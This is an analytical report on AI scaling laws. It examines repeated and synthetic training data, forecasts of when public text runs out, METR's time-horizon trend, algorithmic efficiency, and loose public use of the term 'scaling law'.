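The example holds the number of tokens *processed* fixed, which is different from the amount of text a developer has. People use "data" for at least four things: unique tokens, tokens processed, text quality, and model-generated tokens.

A developer might train on 1 trillion tokens of human-written web text four times and add 1 trillion tokens that a model wrote by rephrasing the originals. The total could be reported as 1 trillion tokens of human text, 2 trillion different tokens, or 5 trillion processed tokens. The Chinchilla formula would use the 5 trillion figure and assume that all of it was new human text of the same quality. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) likewise notes that the classic laws give the same answer whether tokens are fresh or repeated.

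### Reading the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how well repeated data substitutes for new data. They trained over 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and on up to 900 billion tokens. One of the largest trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

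The team replaced the D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Each repetition is worth a little less than the one before.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the unique text |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
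| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 50 | 15.4 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

This makes the fixed-data example look much less bleak. A developer with ten times the compute and no new text can make the model 3.16 times larger and train it on the same 1.4 trillion tokens 3.16 times. Under the formula, this is equivalent to training on 4.2 trillion fresh tokens, so reducible loss falls by about 28%, almost as much as with new text. Muennighoff's team also discounts parameters beyond the best size for the unique text, which would lower the figure slightly. Even if repeated tokens were worth only half as much as fresh ones, loss would still fall by 23%. The shortage has a larger effect after two more tenfold increases in compute, when the developer would need about 32 passes, equivalent to only 14 passes' worth of fresh text.

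In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), Chai and Xiong tested the effect of repeating training text on models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. A second pass over the same text was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models with 300 tokens per parameter. In separate runs on a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

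Repeating text can also make a model worse, which Muennighoff's formula doesn't allow for. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The order also affected the loss, which rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte when one chunk of text was repeated several times before moving on to the next, with the same model size, text and number of passes.

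Better training methods can get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. By penalising large parameters about 30 times more heavily than usual and combining several models, they needed 5.17 times less data than their baseline. They predict from their curves that the gain will persist with more text, but commercial models are trained on far more than 200 million tokens.

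### Better text

Text quality has no agreed unit. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) calls one dataset better than another if training on a similar amount of it produces a better model. This definition is sensible, but it means a forecaster can't know a dataset's quality before someone has trained on it.

Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality score to the Chinchilla formula and find that loss changes predictably with it. They varied quality by injecting controlled amounts of noise. But a textbook and a forum post differ in more than noise, and their formula doesn't yet provide a way to score such differences.

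Comparisons between finished models are even harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits careful data selection for the results of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The two models surely differ in other ways that matter, so the comparison can't measure how much better data helps.

When text is scarce, a different kind of text can sometimes replace it. Muennighoff's team replaced up to half of its English training text with Python code and saw no decline in performance on 19 language tasks. They suggest that doubling the data with code and then training on it four times should work about as well as having eight times as much text.

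### Does synthetic text follow the same law?

Developers can produce almost unlimited text with their own models. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But adding those words to D assumes that they are as useful for training as human text.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, studied documents that a model had rewritten as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. Their law has two terms that the Chinchilla formula lacks:

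L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(r) + F(r, D, T)

Here r is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the amount of natural text. The floor E now depends on r, because training on text unlike the test text leaves an error that more tokens can't remove. F is a penalty for repeating natural text.

When the team measured loss on a broad collection of text, the best share of rewrites rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. For code and mathematics, it rose to 100%. To test the law, the team trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 33 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The model's loss was within 1.1% of the prediction, and a 32% share beat the three others the team tried at that scale (0%, 50% and 100%).

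Synthetic text can therefore follow a scaling law, but one with different terms and with constants that depend on the task and the rewriting model. In this experiment, much of the benefit was probably knowledge the rewriter passed on, since it had trained on code and mathematics that the natural text mostly lacked. About a third of the average improvement came from a single test source made up of computer code, while the rewrites made practically no difference on ordinary web pages from C4.

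A second experiment removed most of that advantage. The team had only 5 billion tokens of natural text, and trained each rewriter on those tokens plus a small set of outside examples. Mixing in the rewrites still beat repeating the natural text alone, for every model size up to 3 billion parameters. This is good evidence that rewriting a limited text is more useful for training than repeating it. The experiment did not include new human text, so it doesn't show that rewrites are as good. Stanford HAI concluded in the spring of 2026 that there is no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a lack of real data in pretraining, and that conclusion therefore still holds.

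Other teams' laws lead to different recommendations. Roberts and colleagues report that *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that a share of about 30% rephrased text worked best, and that rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) projected that paraphrases would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters, but they did help the 22-billion-parameter model.

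The attempts a model makes during RL are another kind of synthetic data. A checker grades them, so they carry information the model did not already have. Villalobos and colleagues think synthetic data is most promising where such checks are easy, as in mathematics, programming and games. The S-shaped curve for RL has little in common with the Chinchilla formula's data term.

Pessimists also overgeneralise about synthetic data. In *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 姚 (2026) warns of "model collapse", in which errors build up as new models train on the output of older ones. This is a real danger when synthetic text replaces human text, but Stanford HAI reports later findings that developers can avoid it by keeping real data in the mix.

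### When would public text run out?

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, predicted in 2022 that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In the revised *Will we run out of data?* (2024), they moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates the supply of text from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, with about 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, it gives a median of 510 trillion tokens. It assumes that 10% to 40% of this is good enough to use, and multiplies the result by up to five because developers can train on the same text repeatedly. The resulting effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion already includes repetition, so a forecaster who multiplies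 it by four for four passes counts the benefit of repetition twice.

The demand projection was the average of two others. One continued the historical growth in dataset size, about 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other started from projected compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. If C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, then C = 6ND and N = D/20, so D = √(20C/6). That is about 400 trillion tokens for a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Training smaller models on more text would bring the date forward, to 2027 with five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters and to 2025 with 100 times.

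The projected date for running out of training text moved from 2024 to 2028 mainly because of two findings. Carefully filtered web text turned out better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Muennighoff's results on repeating training data raised it by another factor of two to five.

The 2022 forecast was wrong, and the 2024 one is still unresolved in December 2026, with its median date two years away. Stanford HAI puts the training sets of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens. That fits the historical trend, which would have reached a little over 40 trillion by early 2026, but it's a weak test because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their datasets. News coverage often gave only the early end of the forecast range. For example, the headline of PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*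 (2024) included the phrase "as early as 2026".

### Does a shortage of text end progress?

Some writers infer a limit on AI itself from the forecast. A Living Library commentary on the AI Index suggests that growth in capability may be approaching a "structural ceiling" because data is limited. 姚 cites the same forecast and writes that adding parameters and compute can hardly bring linear gains any more, but the gains were never linear, even with plenty of new text.

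Villalobos and colleagues, who made the forecast, wrote that using up public text would not necessarily halt progress, and thought developers would probably get past the shortage. They calculated that training larger models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could still bring gains equal to those from up to 100 times more compute with enough data, before the gains levelled off. That calculation extrapolates the Chinchilla formula hundreds of times beyond the data it was fitted to, so the exact factor means little. But Muennighoff's team saw something similar in real training runs. With only 100 million unique tokens, loss kept improving until they had used about 7,000 times the compute that would be best for a single pass.

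A shortage of text would halt AI progress only if it also stopped the gains that don't come from pretraining, such as those behind o3's lead over GPT-4o. Pretraining itself has not stalled, though outsiders don't know how much new text OpenAI used to achieve its recent drop in loss.

The narrower claim that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data is easier to defend. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, attributes this view to a 12-person expert panel. The panel expects further progress from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, so it is predicting a change of method. The article's headline, that scaling is "running out of road", could easily give readers a gloomier impression.

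Optimistic forecasts can also require more data than is available. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Extending a compute curve 10,000-fold from there, with the usual balance between parameters and data, would require 1,500 trillion tokens. That is five times the estimated stock of usable public text, even counting repeated training on the same text. A forecaster who extends the curve that far should say where the other 1,200 trillion tokens will come from, and use a curve fitted to that kind of data.

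## When is a trend over time mistaken for a scaling law?

A scaling law describes how a result changes with an input, such as how far loss falls when a developer uses ten times the compute. Time is not one of its variables. A trend over time also depends on how fast developers add compute and find better methods, so it can speed up or slow down while the scaling law stays the same. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a trend over time despite its name.

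### What happens if compute growth halves

Forecasters often combine compute and better methods into one quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If new methods need a third of the compute for the same result, each operation counts three times. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add when expressed as logarithms:

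growth of effective compute = growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency

Suppose compute grows fourfold each year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, while the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months. Suppose also that task length depends only on effective compute, and that compute growth later slows to a doubling each year.

| | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Task length doubles every |
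|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | ×4 | ×3 | ×12 | 4 months |
| Compute growth halves | ×2 | ×3 | ×6 | 5.5 months |
| Both growth rates halve | ×2 | ×1.7 | ×3.5 | 8 months |

The scaling relation is the same in every row, with ten times the effective compute making the tasks about seven times longer. Someone who mistook the four-month doubling for a law about compute alone would expect a doubling every eight months as soon as compute growth halved. That expectation would be right only if algorithms had contributed nothing, or if their progress slowed too. Algorithmic progress might well slow, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

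### METR's time horizon

The best-known time trend in AI comes from the evaluator METR, which introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR paid skilled people to attempt a range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long they took. It then gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve to their success rates, which can be written as

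p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of time horizons. A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The people METR timed had little background on each task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour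 task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was around 50 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. The speed-up turned out to be real. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That model was released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when seven-month doublings would have given a horizon of about two hours.

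METR then ran short of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* describes even an expanded task set as nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the version this replaced.

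The choice of doubling time greatly affects a forecast. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in roughly 18 months at the slower rate and in under 10 months at the faster one.

### Why the fit can't identify a cause

For the trend up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But the fit uses only the release date and the horizon. Over the same years, developers used more compute, better data and better algorithms, expanded reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer, and gave them better tools. If several of these grew at steady rates, each would make a straight line against the date on a logarithmic axis, and a regression on the date could not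 separate their effects. METR attributed the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and use of tools. A forecaster can't work out from this how much another tenfold increase in compute would add.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. For the study that found faster progress on three of four measures, Epoch AI compared eight formulas, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each formula to the earlier data and judged it mainly by how well it predicted the following six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on the three measures. Because several accelerating curves did nearly as well, Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate, and forecasts six years ahead can differ greatly depending on which curve is used.

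A single straight line fit best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not prepared models for such conditions. But its data covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Looking at companies separately helps a little. A late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Many people credit the later change to AI agents helping with research. But coding agents were not good enough to explain OpenAI's earlier speed-up, and nostalgebraist suggests that both may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement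 learning for reasoning. The data are sparse and noisy, so this explanation is plausible but does not refute the other. The two lead to different forecasts, because a one-time change in training would leave progress on a new, faster line, while AI that speeds up its own development could make the line keep getting steeper.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Yet each company's growth rate had been roughly steady, at three- to fourfold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. A chart of the best available model steepens in much the same way when a company that is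 improving faster overtakes the leader.

### What does one unit of ability mean?

Any claim that progress has "doubled in speed" also assumes that equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal amounts of progress. On METR's logarithmic axis, going from two minutes to four is the same step as going from two hours to four, but on a linear axis the second step is 60 times larger. The same data can therefore look like steady growth on one axis and rapidly accelerating growth on the other, and the data don't determine which axis is proportional to ability.

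Capabilities indexes have a less visible version of this problem. Epoch AI's mathematics index, scaled to be comparable with the ECI, assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right 50% of the time. Each further unit of ability raises that to 73%, 88% and 95%. The formula counts these as three equal improvements, but that is a consequence of choosing this particular S-shaped curve. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

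The choice of tests also matters, because benchmark designers look for questions that separate current models. If new benchmarks cover a narrower or wider range of difficulty than old ones, the index can rise faster or slower for reasons that have little to do with AI. The measures are still useful, because a model with a much higher score is very probably better. Agreement between several measures is also some evidence of a real change, though it would be stronger evidence if they shared fewer programming and mathematics tasks.

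Errors in the human timings also affect METR's time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because if every horizon is too long by the same factor, the whole trend line shifts up and its slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR might have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

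However, more accurate timings would not show how far the trend applies to other kinds of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. In the November update, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An employer can't assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon on software can do three days of a manager's work.

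### OpenAI's loss over time

A plot of loss against date is a time trend, even though loss on a fixed text has a well-defined unit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it.

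The value for one recent OpenAI model is 0.76, and 0.69 is in the middle of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the later rate and more than three years at the earlier rate. The later rate comes from about nine months of releases.

GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, but GPT-4.5, released ten months before GPT-5.2, had a lower loss than either. Mowshowitz attributes this exception to GPT-4.5's larger size. OpenAI then went back to models with weaker pretraining, and its loss rose again. If the horizontal axis showed training compute instead of time, GPT-4.5 would probably sit further to the right and the reversal might disappear. The nearly flat stretch therefore can't show that pretraining had stopped responding to compute, though a reader who took the chart for a scaling law might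 read it that way.

There is also an ordinary explanation for the steep stretch. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated improvements and unused capacity in several quick steps. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. If it is right, part of the fast decline was catching up, and the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Mowshowitz instead thinks the data should make us more confident that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. The dates fit gw's account well, although AI assistance with the research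 could have contributed too.

The capabilities indexes show no matching break in 2026, and METR has proposed a possible explanation. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR research note of 5 December suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, while a benchmark answer can run to thousands. Scores could therefore have risen during the flat stretch because models learned to use longer answers, and then kept the same pace when more of the improvement came from pretraining. METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

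If Ord is right that the curve's shape is an artefact of testing on code, the break in 2026 would be smaller on other text, and there would be less to explain. Outsiders would need to know how much compute OpenAI used to train each of the 13 models to test gw's explanation.

### How much comes from better algorithms?

Without those compute figures, outsiders have to estimate how much of the progress came from algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A result that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP one year would take 10^25 the next. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold, and algorithms account for a little over half of that growth on a log scale.

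Kaplan went further in December 2026, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that were the best available at the time. This is strong evidence that recent progress did not come simply from larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so algorithmic progress may itself depend on having enough compute.

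Effective compute has a deeper weakness, which is that an algorithm may not have one fixed gain. Suppose reducible loss falls as a·C^(−γ₁) with the old method and b·C^(−γ₂) with the new one. The old method would then need G times as much compute to match the new one, where

G = (a/b)^(1/γ₁) · C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain G is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is 10% larger, G grows with compute C as C^0.1, so it doubles when compute grows a thousandfold. A multiplier measured on small models would then be too low for large ones.

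*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found a major case of this. An earlier estimate had put the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. The paper's small-scale experiments, together with published results for other innovations, explained less than a factor of 100. Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. The gains from many other innovations depended little on scale, similar to Hestness and colleagues' earlier finding that better architectures usually move the line without making it steeper.

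Newer experiments also point to slow progress at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year, far below Ho's sixfold estimate. The comparison is rough, because Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks and only public methods. They also warn against concluding that work on models mattered little, since much of it made larger runs possible by keeping them stable and fast enough. A test at 10^19 FLOP can't measure that benefit.

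Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a forecast in which AI takes over AI research and improves algorithms at a runaway pace while compute stays almost fixed. Past efficiency gains could make this forecast look too likely, because some of them appeared only as training runs grew. In his made-up example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain seems to be about 3.3-fold. But when the company uses the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, a gain of 2.5-fold.

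Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice, because he guesses that companies measure their gains every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. His reasoning is sound if the guess is right, but outsiders can't check it, and he asks companies to publish the figures. Even if he is right, the difference could still be large for estimates that span a decade, such as the 22,000-fold one. The two terms in the growth equation are also not independent, which matters for forecasts of a slowdown in compute. Slower compute growth delays the gains that appear only at larger scales, so the second row of the earlier table, where efficiency keeps growing threefold, is probably too optimistic.

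### When extrapolation is still reasonable

A forecaster can extend a time trend without knowing its causes, as long as those causes are likely to continue. METR's horizon grew roughly exponentially from 2019 to 2025 even though models and training methods changed a lot, which suggests that the trend didn't depend on any single method. That supports a forecast for the next year or so, when developers will be using data centres that they are already building. Starting from 27 hours, a year of growth gives a horizon of about 90 hours with seven-month doublings and about 270 hours with 3.6-month doublings. A forecast that includes both reflects the uncertainty better than one that uses only the latest slope. METR will need tasks long enough to measure the result.

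The case for extrapolating the trend weakens when the forecast covers a longer period than the record behind it, or extends past a point where compute growth is likely to change. Nine more years of doubling every 3.6 months would produce a time horizon of about 14 million working years, and nobody knows what a task of that length would be. A forecast for the 2030s needs separate assumptions about how fast compute will grow, how much algorithms will improve with that compute, and how much the two together will improve capabilities, and only the last of these can come from a scaling law.

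## How common is loose use of the term, and how does it spread?

Nobody appears to have counted how often people use "scaling law" loosely in research papers, news stories or policy documents. Such a count would be feasible, because analysts have done similar work on other terms. *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade* (Estrada, 2025) describes how the data company FactSet searched the earnings calls of S&P 500 companies for mentions of "AI". The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed 490,000 transcripts and found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity were about future gains. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2025) studied how the meaning of "language models" shifts in research papers as new models replace old ones.

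To measure how common loose use is, someone would have to read a random sample of sentences containing the term and judge each one, preferably with a second reader judging them independently. Searching for the phrase isn't enough, because it appears in careful papers as well as in sales talks.

Audits of research papers can't replace a count of loose uses. Li and colleagues checked 51 papers on scaling laws, but a sample like that excludes people who use the term without fitting a curve. Poor reporting also differs from loose use, since a paper can name its input and output clearly and still leave out how it fitted the curve.

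*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, a 2024 survey, screened 327 papers and counted any comparison with at least three data points as a scaling study. It found 26 papers that studied scaling with data, 22 with model size and one with compute. Three points are too few to test a power law with a floor, because that curve has three constants to fit. The survey shows how little evidence there was in one field, but not how often people in that field claim to have a law.

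### Twelve public statements

Individual statements can at least illustrate loose use. In *Ignite Keynote* (Nadella, 2024), given at Microsoft's Ignite conference on 19 November 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella said that scaling laws were the force behind AI and that performance was now doubling every six months or so. He said "these are not physical laws" and welcomed scepticism about them, but then announced "the emergence of a new scaling law" for inference compute, with OpenAI's o1 as the example.

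The chipmaker Nvidia's *CES 2025 Highlights* (2025) has a slide titled "From one to three scaling laws". It gives the first law as "more data, larger models, and increased computation improve AI capabilities". The other two are for post-training, which refines a finished model, and for inference. Briski's *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, a company blog post from early 2025, introduces all three by comparing them to empirical laws of nature, such as "what goes up must come down".

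In his February essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI chief executive Altman (2025) wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly training compute, data and inference compute. He added that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", and that the scaling laws predicting this are accurate over many orders of magnitude.

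Sceptical claims have been just as brief. In November 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that scaling with longer training "isn't really holding anymore". The education company DeepLearning.AI ran *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* under a headline about AI companies changing their training strategy "as scaling laws break down". Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly* mentions reports that scaling laws "have begun to stunt" the development of new models, as if the laws themselves were causing the slowdown.

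The AI researcher Sara Hooker makes a more detailed sceptical case. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a January 2026 essay by Dubach, recounts her argument that the simple formula of ever larger models is breaking down. On a public leaderboard, small models increasingly beat much bigger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that performance across diverse tasks tends to improve by a predictable amount when developers increase training compute tenfold. It also warns that scaling laws are not mathematical guarantees and that they predict technical metrics, not value to users. *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026) proposes a law for "institutional fitness", a weighted sum of a model's capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local rules. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck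 AI'?* (2026), a critical paper from November, defines the scaling hypothesis as the idea that performance or capability scales with model size, and argues that both utopian and dystopian visions of AI assume it.

The table shows how well the wording of each statement meets the five checks for a claimed law. "Partly" means, for example, that a statement names a resource but not how to count it, or gives the shape of a formula but not its constants.

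| Statement | Date | Input | Output | Formula | Range | Test on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella: a new law for inference compute | Nov 2024 | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Nadella: performance doubles every six months | Nov 2024 | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Marcus: the training law isn't really holding | Nov 2024 | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*: the laws break down | Late 2024 | No | No | No | No | No |
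| Nvidia: three scaling laws | Jan 2025 | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Briski: like laws of nature | Early 2025 | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Altman: intelligence is the log of resources | Feb 2025 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Windows Central: the laws stunt progress | Feb 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dubach, on Hooker: the formula is breaking down | Jan 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
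| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: ten times the compute, predictable gains | Feb 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| *The Institutional Scaling Law*: fitness against model size | Mar 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*: capability scales with size | Nov 2026 | Partly | No | No | No | No |

The statements in this report are a hand-picked selection of prominent ones and ones that looked loose, so they can't show how common loose use is or whether optimists are more prone to it than sceptics.

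A statement can fail the checks and still be true. A keynote speaker has no room to list constants and can rely on a law that somebody else has tested. But the claim must then use the same input and output as that law, and most of these don't. Hooker's comparison does best because it names both parameter counts and a particular leaderboard. However, the models come from different developers, with different training data and methods, while a scaling law holds those fixed, so a small recent model can beat a large old one even if the law is exactly right.

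### The recurring errors

The most common error in the table is changing what the laws predict. The original laws predict loss, but nine of the twelve statements name no measurable output, only something like "intelligence" or "capabilities". Careful writers make this error too. Ord, who has criticised how several scaling curves are interpreted, introduced scaling laws in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) as relationships that govern how AI capabilities improve.

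Altman's formula is hard to test because he doesn't say how he measures intelligence. If "intelligence" meant lower loss, a logarithm would be the wrong shape. Starting from Gopher's budget, the published Chinchilla formula predicts that loss will fall by about 0.07 with the first tenfold increase in compute, 0.05 with the next and 0.035 with the one after that. With a logarithm, loss would fall by 0.07 every time and reach its irreducible minimum before the end of the fourth tenfold increase. Some other measure of intelligence might well rise with the logarithm of compute.

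*The Institutional Scaling Law* has the same swap inside an equation. It defines capability as

C = 1 − (N_c/N)^α

where N is model size and N_c is a constant, and it takes α ≈ 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues. In their formula, (N_c/N)^α is the loss, and N_c is about 88 trillion parameters. With that value, GPT-3 would have a capability of about −0.6, and so would every other model of its size. A smaller N_c would avoid negative numbers, but the exponent would still be a measurement of how loss falls.

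Sceptics use the term loosely when they treat a plateau in benchmark scores as the failure of a scaling law. PYMNTS's *AI Progress Shifts Beyond Raw Data and Computing Power* links slowing gains from scaling laws to plateaus on MMLU, an exam-style test. But scores on such a test can level off while loss keeps falling as the scaling law predicts.

One scaling law became three when people swapped in different inputs. Nvidia's law for post-training is particularly odd because Briski lists pruning and quantization among its methods, which make a model smaller or cheaper to run. The law also has no single quantity to put on the horizontal axis. Briski estimates that post-training could take around 30 times the compute of the original pretraining, but that is the total for hundreds or thousands of separate models that different users derive from the original, and none of that compute makes the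 original model better.

Definitions have widened in the same way. An early version of *Scaling Laws*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, by leogao, lists compute, data and parameters as the inputs. A later version, by riley and plex, adds inference compute, the size of the model's input and the number of training steps, and accepts any "evaluation metric of interest" as the output.

Replacing the input with the date turns a scaling law into a time trend, as in Nadella's six-month doubling. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* contains a sceptical version of the same mistake, a "slowdown in the scaling laws". A scaling law has no speed, so it can't slow down, although the growth of compute can. Researchers at Tsinghua University have even called a time trend a law. According to the essay *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, their "Densing Law" is that the number of parameters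 a model needs for a given capability halves about every 3.5 months. The essay attributes much of the confusion about scaling to the word "law", but doesn't object to the name "Densing Law".

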